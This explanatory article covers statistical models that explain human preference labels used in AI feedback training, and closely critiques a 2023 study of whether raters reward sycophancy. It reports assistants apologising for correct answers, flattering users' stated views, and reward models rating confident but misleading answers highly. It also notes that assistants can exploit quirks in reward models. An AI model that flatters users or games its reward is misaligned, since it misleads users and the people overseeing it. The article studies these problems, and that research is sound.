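# Explaining human preference data through interpretable features: methods, results and limits

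## What does a preference label record, and why describe it by features?

Interpretable models of preference data are statistical models that relate people's choices between AI responses to properties a reader can name, such as "more truthful" or "more concise". They are fitted to preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label showing which response a person (the rater) preferred. AI developers collect hundreds of thousands of these pairs and train assistants on them. The label doesn't include the rater's reason, so it is the same whether the rater preferred an answer because it was accurate or because it agreed with something they had just said.

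Developers use the pairs for reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks this method into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect preference pairs and train a reward model on them, usually another language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, the score. Third, they adjust the first model so that its responses score well. The assistant can therefore pick up whatever the raters rewarded, on purpose or not.

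### What the raters were doing

An early and widely used dataset, hh-rlhf, comes from the AI company Anthropic. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers chat with a language model and pick one of two replies at each turn, as described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For half of the project, the workers picked the more helpful and honest reply. For the other half, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more *harmful* reply, so those labels mark the worse reply. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" meant.

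The interface also let workers say how strong a preference was. Bai and colleagues dropped the comparisons with the weakest preference and ignored the strength of the rest, so they treated mild and emphatic preferences the same. Such simplification is common. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) describes how developers often reduce rankings to one chosen and one rejected response because such data are easy to train on.

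The label can also depart from the instructions. Bai and colleagues told their workers that lying isn't helpful, but the workers, who weren't expected to check facts, still often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work. Such a label is supposed to mean "more helpful and honest", but it probably records something closer to "looks well sourced".

Raters often disagree. Bai and colleagues found about 63% agreement between their own researchers and the crowdworkers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, reports that its trained labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If raters are independent draws from one pool and every pair of responses is equally contentious, 72.6% agreement corresponds to a split of about 84 to 16 on each pair, so a model that ignores who the rater is can predict at most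 about 84% of the labels. The limit is lower if some pairs are more contentious than others.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) make this view explicit in *How Humans Help LLMs*. For each pair of responses, some share of the population would prefer response A, and the label is one draw from that population. There is usually no true label to check it against. They also account for carelessness by assuming that raters sometimes choose by coin flip. If 80% of people would prefer A and one label in ten is a coin flip, A wins 77% of the time. You can't tell from a single label whether the rater sincerely held a minority view or flipped a coin.

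Four public datasets recur in this literature, and their labels come from rather different situations:

- hh-rlhf, just described, holds conversations between crowdworkers and Anthropic's models. Bai and colleagues report about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 from the attempts to provoke harm.
- LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is an open website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) notes that the site reveals the models' names only after the vote. The platform's own paper, *Chatbot Arena* (2024), promised a release of 100,000 votes. The data do not identify the voters, according to *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), and one person may have voted many times.
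- PRISM covers 1,500 people from 75 countries in 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had them rate each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", stored as a number from 1 to 100. Analysts can turn those ratings into preference pairs, at the cost of the distances between them.
- Community Alignment, from Meta, holds 233,319 comparisons by raters in five countries. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, also collected a written explanation for 44% of the annotations.

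### From a score to named features

The standard model of choices between two things goes back to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry, who formalised it in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues recount in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (2026). It gives each item a hidden score r, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the gap between the scores:

P(A preferred) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

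The function σ turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

The Bradley-Terry model suits chess players or sports teams, who build up a record against many opponents. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) examines its assumptions when each combination of prompt and response is treated as a "player". Most such players appear in very few matches, so a reward model can't estimate a separate score for each and has to learn a single function that maps text to a score. Training adjusts that function to make −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) small on average. This penalty is 0.69 when the scores tie, 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that this amounts to logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a two-way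 outcome, applied to differences in reward.

Only the gap between the two scores counts, so anything that adds the same amount to both cancels out. A preference label therefore doesn't record whether both answers were excellent or both were dreadful. LMArena lets voters say "both bad", but *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* drops those votes before fitting a Bradley–Terry model.

The formula describes people's choices passably well. Bai and colleagues compared their reward models' predictions with people's choices and found that the predicted probabilities were very accurate for models trained only on helpfulness data and slightly underconfident for models trained on the mixture. But the formula uses one score per item, which implies one consistent ranking. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their preferences. Fang and colleagues discuss this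 limitation.

The bigger trouble, for anyone who wants reasons, is that the function r is opaque. A reward model can predict the choice quite well, as Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) note in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, and offer no insight into why. Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, replaced the opaque score with a weighted sum of features:

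r(A) = β₁f₁(A) + β₂f₂(A) + … + βₖfₖ(A)

Here f₁(A) might be how factual response A is, f₂(A) how readable, and each β is a coefficient that the data determine. Write the same sum for B and subtract:

r(A) − r(B) = β₁[f₁(A) − f₁(B)] + … + βₖ[fₖ(A) − fₖ(B)]

Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry formula gives an ordinary logistic regression whose inputs are feature differences. The theory of choice is the same, and the only change is that the score must now be a sum of named terms.

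Go and colleagues had a language model score each response separately on 13 features. Sharma and colleagues, in their 2023 study of sycophancy (seeking a person's approval in unwanted ways), had a language model compare the two responses directly. This labelling model gives each feature a feature label x: +1 if the first response has more of the feature, −1 if the second has more, and 0 if there is no difference. The label replaces the difference f(A) − f(B) but is coarser, since a response that is one word shorter and a response half the length can both get a +1 for "more concise".

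The coefficients live on a scale called log-odds. The odds of A winning are its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. Rearranging the formula gives

ln[p / (1 − p)] = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ

so each coefficient is the amount that a label of +1 adds to A's log-odds. Zero means an even chance.

The following example, worked by hand, uses invented text and coefficients. A user writes that leaves turn yellow because frost burns them, and asks whether that's right. Response A: "No. The tree breaks down its green chlorophyll, and yellow pigment that was already there shows through." Response B: "Yes, frost burns them."

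| Feature | Feature label | Coefficient | Label × coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| more truthful | +1 | 0.8 | +0.8 |
| more concise | −1 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| agrees with the user | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Sum | | | +0.1 |

The probability that the rater prefers A is σ(0.1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.1)) ≈ 0.525. Although truthfulness has the largest of the three coefficients, the rater is only slightly more likely to choose A, the correct answer, because B is shorter and matches what the user already believes.

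If B were just as wrong and just as short but blamed a lack of water instead of frost, neither response would agree with the user. The third label would become 0, the sum would rise to 0.6, and A's chance would rise to 65%. Agreeing with the user therefore raised B's chance by 12 percentage points. The effect would be smaller in a lopsided pair. If the other features summed to 3, the same 0.5 would lower A's chance only from 95% to 92%. A coefficient always multiplies the odds by the same factor (here e^0.5, about 1.65), but its effect on the probability depends on the pair's other features. So researchers often also report a win-rate change, which is the change in a response's predicted chance of winning when it has the feature. Movva and colleagues average it over a dataset, comparing pairs where the first response has more of the feature with pairs where the second does.

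This simple version also gives each feature one coefficient for all prompts. Brevity may help a response when someone asks a yes-or-no question and hurt it when they ask for a tutorial, but the fitted coefficient will fall between the two effects.

### What a dataset can measure

A coefficient describes a dataset, and three separate processes produce a dataset. Movva and colleagues write them as a product:

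Pr(prompt) × Pr(two responses | prompt) × Pr(label | prompt, responses)

Someone writes a prompt, something (usually a language model) generates the responses, and then a rater chooses between them. The prompts and responses limit which preferences raters can express, so the coefficients don't describe the raters alone.

Movva and colleagues distinguish measurable preferences, which are features that differ between the two responses in at least some pairs, from expressed preferences, which are features that predict the label. Measurable preferences can be found without labels, so a developer can check a set of responses for them before paying anyone to judge the responses.

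If a feature never differs within a pair, its label x is always 0, and the term βx disappears from the equation. A coefficient of 5 then fits the choices as well as −5, and adding raters or more pairs of the same kind won't help determine which is right. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, others a secular one. If the model only produces secular replies, the data will contain nothing about that preference, however strongly the raters hold it.

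They also show that this happens in practice. They took 21 language models, sampled four responses to each of a set of everyday prompts, and checked which values the responses reflected. On average, only 15% of the sets of four contained any response leaning towards traditional values, and 30% contained any leaning towards "survival" values, meaning economic and physical security. Their survey of 15,000 people in five countries, though, found wide variation on these dimensions. Asking one model for four responses that "represent diverse values" raised the figures to 60% and 53%, and they used this method to build Community Alignment.

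Researchers sometimes deliberately limit variation in responses. Kirk and colleagues instructed the models in PRISM to use 50 words or fewer, partly to keep length from confounding the preferences. But Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found that the median response was 57 words and that length, formatting and refusal language were associated with the ratings at least as strongly as their text measures of the qualities PRISM had asked people about, such as factuality. This is a good reason to study features that questionnaires leave out. Because PRISM restricted length, though, I wouldn't apply its estimates for length to LMArena.

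The opposite case also occurs, in which a feature is measurable but barely expressed. Movva and colleagues found their features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a dense numerical representation of text as a few active features. In Community Alignment, 12% of pairs differed in whether the response framed the answer as depending on the user's preferences and circumstances, and this changed the predicted win rate by only 1 point. A similar share, 13%, differed in their emphasis on sustainability, but emphasizing it lowered a response's predicted win rate by 34 points. When the researchers read the pairs, the main explanation seemed to be that the prompts had nothing to do with sustainability, so the raters were probably penalizing irrelevance.

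### Auditing a dataset, or building a reward model

People fit these models for two purposes, and a model that is good enough for one may be useless for the other.

The first purpose is to audit a dataset by finding out what it rewards before training on it. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* observes that developers often train reward models on a few public datasets, so a quirk in one of them can spread widely. Datasets can also conflict, which a developer would want to know before mixing them. Movva and colleagues found that LMArena voters tend to vote against refusals, while hh-rlhf raters tend to prefer a refusal to a response that goes along with a violent or illegal request. For an audit, a feature only has to predict the label, because, as Movva and colleagues say, a model can learn a feature whether or not it caused anyone's choice. Claims about what people wanted need much stronger evidence.

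The second purpose is to use the weighted sum as the reward model. Go and colleagues argue that conventional reward models learn accidental patterns in their training data, which an assistant can then exploit during its own training, and that using a short list of meaningful features reduces this risk. A person can also inspect the coefficients. This use is more demanding than an audit because the model has to score responses unlike any in the dataset, one at a time. Go and colleagues can do this because they rate each response separately. Feature labels of +1, −1 and 0 are defined only for pairs, so anyone using them would need a reference response to compare against.

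Both uses depend on the list of features. If the list for hh-rlhf had no entry for broken links, an auditor might see only that raters liked detailed, informative answers, and an assistant trained on the resulting score could keep inventing links.

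## How did the 2023 sycophancy study explain raters' choices?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, used feature labels and a regression to find out whether raters reward sycophancy. The researchers, at Anthropic, had found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. For instance, the assistants would apologise for correct answers when a user challenged them, or praise an argument more if the user claimed to like it. Developers had trained all five partly on human feedback, so raters' preferences were an obvious possible cause.

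The researchers used the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf as evidence. Its raters held the conversations themselves, so "the user's beliefs" are the beliefs the rater expressed in the chat, whether sincerely or while playing a part.

### Twenty-four questions about each pair

The researchers had Claude 2, Anthropic's assistant at the time, brainstorm features that might matter. They then grouped the ones with the same or similar meanings and kept 24. Sorted roughly by kind, these are:

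| Kind | Features |
|---|---|
| Fit with the user | agrees with beliefs the user stated, agrees with beliefs the user implied, matches the user's writing style |
| Tone | authoritative, empathetic, friendly, polite, optimistic, motivating, funny, entertaining, engaging |
| Content | truthful, relevant, informative, rigorous, logically sound, better supported, persuasive |
| Writing | well written, grammatically sound, structured, concise, higher reading age |

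The list omits some obvious candidates. No question covers refusals, or formatting such as headings and bullet points. None covers length alone, since the question about concision also covers whether the response stays on topic. If raters simply liked longer answers, this preference could only show up in the regression through features like "informative" or "rigorous".

GPT-4 assigned the feature labels. For each feature, it received the conversation, a question and the two responses, marked A and B. The prompt asked it to consider that the two might be similar in this respect, in which case the answer would be C, and to explain its choice in one sentence. The prompt was "zero-shot" (it contained no worked examples) and didn't reveal which response the rater had picked. A, B and C correspond to feature labels of +1, −1 and 0. The researchers labelled 15,000 randomly chosen pairs this way,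 producing 360,000 feature labels.

The wording of the questions matters because GPT-4's answers are the regression's only inputs. The truthfulness question is "Which of the following assistant responses is more truthful? Truthful responses are objectively correct." Authoritative responses are "written in confident, commanding, or forceful ways and may not adequately express nuance", so a +1 for this feature can indicate a fault. One of the two belief questions asks which response "agrees better with the preferences, biases, and beliefs explicitly stated by the human", and the other asks the same about implied ones.

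The two belief questions don't separate sycophancy, which is unwanted agreement, from wanted agreement. Neither question covers whether the belief is true, and both include preferences as well as beliefs. If a user asks for a vegetarian recipe and only one response contains no meat, that response agrees better with the user's stated preference, but it isn't sycophantic.

The researchers checked labels by hand and concluded that GPT-4 did the task well, though they give no error rate. They say some labels may be wrong but don't think this matters much in such a large dataset. They also got qualitatively similar results when Claude 2 did the labelling. I'm a bit more concerned about labelling errors, because random mistakes tend to shrink a coefficient towards zero, and collecting more pairs doesn't fix that. Systematic mistakes are worse, because if GPT-4 tended to mistake confident answers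 for truthful ones, it would do so across all 15,000 pairs.

### How much does 71.3% show?

The study used the logistic regression on feature labels described earlier, with a Laplace prior, which pulls small coefficients towards zero. The model predicted the rater's choice in 71.3% of 1,000 held-out pairs. Sharma and colleagues call this comparable to a reward model with 52 billion parameters, for which they give a figure of about 72% on the same data, citing Bai and colleagues.

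With only 1,000 pairs, luck plays a part. The standard error is

√(0.713 × 0.287 / 1000) ≈ 0.0143

or 1.43 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about ±2.8 points. The regression's true accuracy could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 68.5% to 74.1%. Even if the 72% were exact, the regression might be 3.5 points worse than the reward model or 2.1 points better.

It's also unclear how similar the two tests were. Bai and colleagues chart the accuracy of reward models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and report separate results for each kind in an appendix. Sharma and colleagues don't specify which result they mean. A better comparison would test both models on the same pairs and count the pairs that only one model gets right.

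Two models can be about equally accurate without relying on the same features. Models that are right on 71.3% and 72% of pairs could agree on as few as 43% of them. The real figure is probably much higher, but we can't tell from the accuracies alone whether the reward model relies on anything like these 24 features.

The 71.3% accuracy may also be slightly inflated. The researchers chose the scale of the prior by its accuracy on a validation set, and the appendix also describes the 1,000 held-out pairs as a validation set. If these were the same pairs, 71.3% is the best of several attempts. With five unrelated models that each have a true accuracy of 70%, the best would score about 71.7% on average in a test of 1,000 pairs. But versions of one regression that differ only in the prior make mostly the same predictions, so the inflation here is probably a fraction of a percentage point.

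A more useful baseline would be GPT-4's accuracy when asked directly which response is better, but Sharma and colleagues don't report one. Questions like "which is more relevant?" or "which is better written?" come close to asking for an overall verdict. The result therefore supports the claim that GPT-4's answers to these questions contain much of the information a model can use to predict these raters' choices. Describing it as two dozen coefficients matching 52 billion parameters would be misleading, because GPT-4 did most of the evaluation.

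### Which features mattered

The researchers estimated the coefficients by drawing 6,000 plausible sets of them, and reported the median and range for each feature. They expressed each effect as σ(coefficient), the chance that raters prefer the first response when it has more of that feature and the two responses are equal on all the others.

The largest effect raised a response's chance of being preferred by about 6 percentage points, from 50% to 56%. The corresponding coefficient is ln(0.56 / 0.44) ≈ 0.24. Matching the user's beliefs comes first in the chart of results, followed by being authoritative, empathetic, relevant and truthful. Being concise, optimistic or funny comes last.

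Small effects can add up, because a good response is likely to have the advantage on several features at once. If a response had the advantage on eight features, each with a coefficient of 0.15 (an invented figure), the sum would be 1.2 and raters would prefer that response 77% of the time.

Raters also rewarded truthfulness, which can conflict with agreement, as in the earlier example of the yellow leaves. The coefficient for matching beliefs was 0.24. If we take 0.16 for truthfulness as an illustration, a response that corrects the user would beat one that agrees with the user's false belief 48% of the time, other things being equal. But this prediction only adds two average effects. The regression has no separate term for agreeing with a *false* belief, so we can't use it to tell how raters behaved in the cases that matter most for sycophancy.

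Sharma and colleagues also don't report how often each feature label was nonzero. Anyone auditing the dataset would need to know this, because a feature that differs in one pair out of 20 affects far fewer choices than one with the same coefficient that differs in half of them.

### Two belief questions, one result

Sharma and colleagues mention 23 features in the main text, but the appendix contains 24 questions. They probably combined the two belief questions when reporting results, which leaves 23 rows in the chart.

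The researchers reported the combined effect of stated and implied beliefs because they thought the separate effects might be unreliable. Across the 6,000 sampled sets of coefficients, when the coefficient for stated beliefs was high, the one for implied beliefs tended to be low. The correlation was about −0.3, the strongest between any two features. A negative correlation like this happens when two features often have the same label. If they always had the same label, the data would determine only the sum of their coefficients, so 0.20 + 0.04 would fit as well as 0.12 + 0.12.

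Combining the two coefficients probably helped belief-matching reach the top of the chart, since every other feature has only one. If the combined coefficient is about 0.24 and splits evenly, each belief question alone would raise a response's chance of being preferred only from 50% to 53%. The correlation of −0.3 between the two coefficients is also fairly mild. Knowing one exactly would reduce uncertainty about the other by only roughly 5%. The researchers could reasonably have shown the two separately.

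There is still a good case for combining the two features, because both measure agreement with the user and an assistant could learn either. But combining "truthful" with "logically sound" would probably have moved those features up the chart as well.

### Does the ranking hold up?

The researchers ran two sensitivity analyses. In the first, they refitted the regression six times, leaving out a random sixth of the data each time. They took the consistent trends in the estimates as a sign that they had enough data to separate the features.

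This is a fairly weak test because each refit keeps five sixths of the original pairs. In an ordinary regression, leaving out a random sixth of the data typically moves an estimate by a bit less than half its standard error (√(6/5 − 1) ≈ 0.45). So the six fits could look similar even if a new sample would give a noticeably different ranking.

The test also removes pairs at random, but leaving out one rater at a time might be more informative. Bai and colleagues report that their most prolific crowdworkers, roughly 20 people, produced about 80% of the data, and that a typical conversation included about four comparisons. A random five sixths of the pairs would still include many from each of the busiest raters, so if a few of them particularly liked agreement, all six refits would reflect that preference.

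In the second analysis, the researchers removed one feature at a time and refitted the regression on the rest to see how much the other coefficients would change if a relevant feature had been overlooked. Individual effects varied, but the overall trends were consistent. This suggests that the trends would also hold if the study had overlooked features similar to the ones removed, but it is little evidence about very different features.

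Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features in both analyses, but authoritativeness was more predictive under some conditions. You might expect this when the researchers removed one of the two belief questions, because the combined effect then lost one of its parts.

Authoritativeness probably deserves more attention than it got, given that the question defines it partly as a lack of nuance. Bai and colleagues had seen a related problem in their reward model. They tested it on comparisons designed to measure helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and found three cases where it was confidently wrong. In all three, it scored a sophisticated-sounding but misleading answer above an admission of ignorance. In the worst case, which was about how US presidential elections work, it scored a fluent explanation with subtle errors far above the better response, an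 apology for not knowing. Anthropic researchers had written the explanation, so it was probably unlike the responses in the training data. Still, the mistake is what you'd expect from a model trained on the choices of raters who like confident answers.

### From "somewhat incentivizes" to "driven by"

Sharma and colleagues state their main finding cautiously, writing that the data "somewhat incentivizes" responses that match the user's biases, beliefs and preferences. In the abstract, they omit "somewhat" and write only that such responses are more likely to be preferred. They conclude more broadly that sycophancy is "likely driven in part" by human preferences, which they also base on other experiments, including one on misconceptions and one in which they optimised responses against a reward model.

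A summary on a personal website, also titled *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, gives the paper's central causal claim as "sycophancy is driven by the human preference data used in RLHF", omitting the qualifiers "likely" and "in part". The paper's regression can't support this stronger claim, because its largest effect raises a response's chance of being preferred only from 50% to 56%.

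Newer evidence supports the cautious wording. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify users' claims as valid, invalid, contested or something else, and to rate each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. They applied this to 18,060 comparisons from hh-rlhf in which the user had made a claim. The preferred response was more agreeable in 35.5% of them, less agreeable in 24.9%, and equally agreeable in 39.6%.

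Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won about 59% of the time. This is close to the 56% in the 2023 regression, but the two figures measure different things, and the newer one doesn't hold other features fixed.

The gap between "more agreeable" and "less agreeable" varied with the type of claim and whether it was valid. It was 14.5 points for valid factual claims, 15.1 points for valid claims about the user's own actions or work, and only 3.4 points for invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters. So at least some of the raters' apparent preference for agreement was a preference for agreeing with users who were right, as a helpful assistant should.

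It doesn't explain why the gap was 14.7 points for *contested* moral and interpersonal claims, though, which is about as large as for valid factual ones. The 3.4-point figure may also be imprecise, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues report results for any group with more than 100 comparisons, and a group that small would have a margin of error of around 15 points.

The results also differ in other datasets. For invalid moral and interpersonal claims, the gap was −2.3 points in Community Alignment but 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where visitors often preferred the more validating response when the user was wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that raters generally like agreement and models learn flattery from them. They suggest that the differences partly reflect who the raters are and what instructions they receive, neither of which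 is among the 24 features.

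## What does a sparse Bayesian regression do with the feature labels?

An ordinary logistic regression picks whichever coefficients fit the raters' choices best. Sharma and colleagues added a second ingredient called a prior, a probability distribution that sets out how large the coefficients are likely to be before the choices come into it. Their full model is the regression described earlier, plus a prior on each coefficient:

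P(first response preferred) = σ(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ), with each βᵢ ~ Laplace(0, b)

The Laplace distribution has the density

p(β) = e^(−|β|/b) / 2b

The prior on each coefficient has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides, so it gives equal probability to raters liking or disliking a feature. The scale b is a coefficient's average distance from zero under this prior.

The researchers settled on b = 0.01, which makes the prior very tight. Under this prior, a typical feature raises a response's chance of winning only from 50% to 50.25%, and 95% of coefficients lie between −0.03 and 0.03. If the 2023 study's combined coefficient for matching the user's beliefs splits into 0.12 for each question, the prior probability of a coefficient at least that far from zero is about 1 in 160,000. The 15,000 choices clearly outweighed the prior, but the prior still affected the estimates.

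### From prior to posterior

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each set of coefficients by the probability of the observed choices given that set. Rescaling these products to sum to 1 gives the posterior distribution, which shows how plausible each set is given both the prior and the choices.

This posterior has no simple formula, and a grid with ten values for each of 24 coefficients would have 10²⁴ points, too many to evaluate. Researchers therefore use Markov chain sampling, which starts from one set of coefficients and repeatedly moves to another, following rules that make it visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Sharma and colleagues used the No-U-Turn Sampler, which takes long steps guided by the slope of the posterior and ends a path when it starts to double back. They ran four chains, each with 500 warm-up draws to reach the plausible region and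 then 1,500 more.

Each draw is a complete set of coefficients. The middle 95% of the draws for one coefficient form its 95% credible interval. If the model and prior are right, the coefficient has a 95% chance of lying inside that interval. To estimate the combined effect of two features, an analyst can add their coefficients within each draw and summarise the sums.

### Where exact zeros come from

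Taking logarithms turns the posterior into a sum:

log posterior = log-probability of the choices − (|β₁| + … + |βₖ|) / b + constant

The most probable coefficients maximise this sum. The lasso, a regression method that Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996, maximises the same expression, with a penalty of 1/b per unit of coefficient, which is 100 here.

The lasso can set a coefficient to exactly zero because its penalty is proportional to |β|, which has a corner there. Any move away from zero immediately adds 100 per unit to the penalty, so the coefficient stays at zero unless the fit improves faster than that. A normal (bell-shaped) prior gives a penalty proportional to β², which is almost flat near zero, so it shrinks coefficients but doesn't eliminate them.

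The full posterior has no exact zeros either, because the Laplace distribution is continuous and the probability of drawing exactly zero is nil. Sharma and colleagues report the median of the draws, so the prior didn't remove any of their features.

### What the prior costs a feature

Suppose a feature differs in 7,500 of the 15,000 pairs and is unrelated to the other features. The choices alone give it a coefficient of 0.30, or a win rate of 57.4%. Each fairly even pair contributes about ¼ to the information about the coefficient, so the prior pulls the estimate towards zero by about

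100 / (7,500 / 4) ≈ 0.053

That leaves 0.247, or a win rate of 56.1%. Estimates below 0.053 vanish from the most probable solution.

With a single feature, the lasso's estimated win rate is exactly what we would get if 100 of the feature's wins had been losses. Responses with this feature won 4,308 of the 7,500 pairs, so the lasso's estimate is 4,208 out of 7,500, or 56.1%. If the feature's wins are within 100 of an even split, its coefficient is zero.

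A fixed charge of 100 wins hardly matters to a common feature, but it can wipe out a rare one:

| Pairs in which the feature differs | Win rate needed for a positive coefficient | What a true 57.4% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | above 50.7% | 56.8% |
| 7,500 | above 51.3% | 56.1% |
| 1,500 | above 56.7% | 50.8% |
| 750 | above 63.3% | 50% |
| 200 | impossible | 50% |

Using the posterior median instead hardly helps. For the feature that differs in 750 pairs, the median is about 0.009, which corresponds to a win rate of 50.2%. This makes the 2023 ranking harder to interpret. Being funny ranked near the bottom, but that may be because few pairs contained a joke.

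Readers can't see the pull toward zero from the credible interval. In the 7,500-pair example, the interval runs from about 0.20 to 0.29, which excludes the 0.30 that the choices alone would give. However, the posterior keeps weak evidence that the lasso discards. If the choices alone gave 0.04, the most probable coefficient would be zero, but there would still be a 78% posterior probability that the true coefficient is positive.

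Sharma and colleagues chose b by held-out accuracy, which is a poor guide to coefficient size. Halving every coefficient halves the sum without changing its sign, so the model predicts the same preferences with the same accuracy. The Laplace prior subtracts from coefficients rather than halving them, so it does change some predictions, but accuracy is still fairly insensitive to the coefficients' overall size. The average of −log σ, the penalty used to train reward models, would be a better criterion because it depends on how confident the predictions are. The study's largest effect, about 6 percentage points, is probably an underestimate for this reason. Even a feature that differed in all 15,000 pairs would lose about 0.027 from its coefficient.

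### Priors that spare large coefficients

The Laplace prior pulls large coefficients as hard as small ones. Two well-known alternatives avoid this.

Toby Mitchell and John Beauchamp proposed the spike-and-slab prior in 1988. Each coefficient is either exactly zero (the spike) or drawn from a broad distribution (the slab), and the analyst sets the prior chance of each. The posterior then includes the probability that a feature's coefficient isn't zero. In the 7,500-pair example, a coefficient of 0.30 is 13 standard errors from zero, so this probability is almost 1 and the estimate barely changes. For an estimate of 0.04, the probability depends on the slab's width. With even prior odds and a normal slab, it is 34% if the slab's standard deviation is 0.2 and 9% if it is 1. The posterior can also be hard to compute, since 24 features that can each be in or out give about 16.8 million combinations.

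Carlos Carvalho, Nicholas Polson and James Scott introduced the horseshoe prior in 2009. It gives each coefficient a normal prior whose width is the product of two scales. The first is shared by all the features and is usually small, which pulls every coefficient towards zero, while the second is specific to each feature and is occasionally very large, which lets that feature's coefficient stay far from zero. Most coefficients therefore shrink either almost completely or hardly at all, and the prior is named after the U-shaped distribution of the amount of shrinkage. If the shared scale is small, a coefficient of 0.30 in the example would shrink by only about 2 / (0.30 × 1,875) ≈ 0.004, compared with 0.053 under the Laplace prior. As with the Laplace prior, no draw is exactly zero.

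Sharma and colleagues had 625 pairs per feature, so overfitting wasn't a serious danger and a much weaker prior would probably have worked. The choice of prior matters more when an automatic method produces hundreds of candidate features.

### When features go together

Features often overlap, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate in a regression, a problem called collinearity. In a model with two features whose labels have a correlation of r, the standard error of each coefficient grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − r²), so it more than doubles when r is 0.9.

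The Laplace prior doesn't help divide credit between two labels that are always identical, because it equally penalises every split of the same total between two positive coefficients. A normal prior would favour an even split. When two labels are only nearly identical, the lasso tends to keep one and drop the other, and a slightly different sample can change which one it keeps. So a zero coefficient doesn't show that raters ignored the feature.

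Sharma and colleagues took the low correlations between their other coefficients as further evidence that they had enough data. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because collinearity spread across many features barely shows up in the correlation between any two coefficients. For example, if GPT-4 tended to give whichever response it favored a +1 on every feature, all 24 labels might have correlations of 0.8 with each other. If we ignore the prior, the correlation between any two coefficients would then be only about −0.04, but each standard error would be 2.2 times as large as with uncorrelated labels.

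The variance inflation factor detects this because it measures how much the variance of a coefficient grows because of *all* the other features together. Here it would be 4.8. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reports factors below 2 for all its features, so collinearity made the standard errors at most 1.4 times as large.

### Why a raw win rate differs from a coefficient

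A simpler analysis would count, for each feature, how often the response with more of it won. The result can differ from the regression's in either direction.

Suppose raters care only about how informative a response is, with a coefficient of 0.5, so the more informative response wins 62% of the time. If the longer response is the more informative one in 80% of pairs, longer responses will win 0.8 × 62% + 0.2 × 38% ≈ 57% of the time, even though length has a coefficient of zero. The raw win rate can also understate a feature's effect. A feature with a coefficient of 0.5 wins 62% of the time when the responses are otherwise equal, but only 55% if other features add 2 to the log-odds in half the pairs and subtract 2 in the rest.

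Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) report both measures in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*. They asked language models, not people, to choose between pairs of numbers, baby names or fictional cities. The larger number won 70% to 79% of the time, depending on the model. In three of the five models, the number with the larger digit sum also won 62% to 64% of the time. But larger numbers tend to have larger digit sums, so a single preference could produce both results. The raw figures were sometimes larger than the regression's and sometimes smaller, and Blumer and colleagues give much the same two reasons as above.

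*Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) scores features only one at a time. A feature's score is the number of pairs where it agrees with the choice minus the number where it disagrees, divided by the total. For people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, matching the source's intent scored 0.596 and matching its formality scored 0.594. Without ties, a score of 0.6 means that the feature agreed with the choice in 80% of pairs. Separate scores can't show whether people cared about both qualities or about only one that usually came with the other.

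### Controlling for length and formatting

Length goes along with many other features, so researchers often include it as a control. Leaderboards do this too. A ranking model with style control has the form

P(A preferred) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ × style difference)

where s_A and s_B are the strengths of the language models that wrote the responses. Here the strengths are what people want to know, and the style coefficient γ is there to keep them honest.

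Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang tried to explain why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high in Chatbot Arena and Claude so low. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (August 2024), they controlled for length and Markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold text), and the ranking changed. A later version of the method, described in LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, adds the number of emojis and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. The ranking in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) also adjusts for loading time, which isn't a property of the text.

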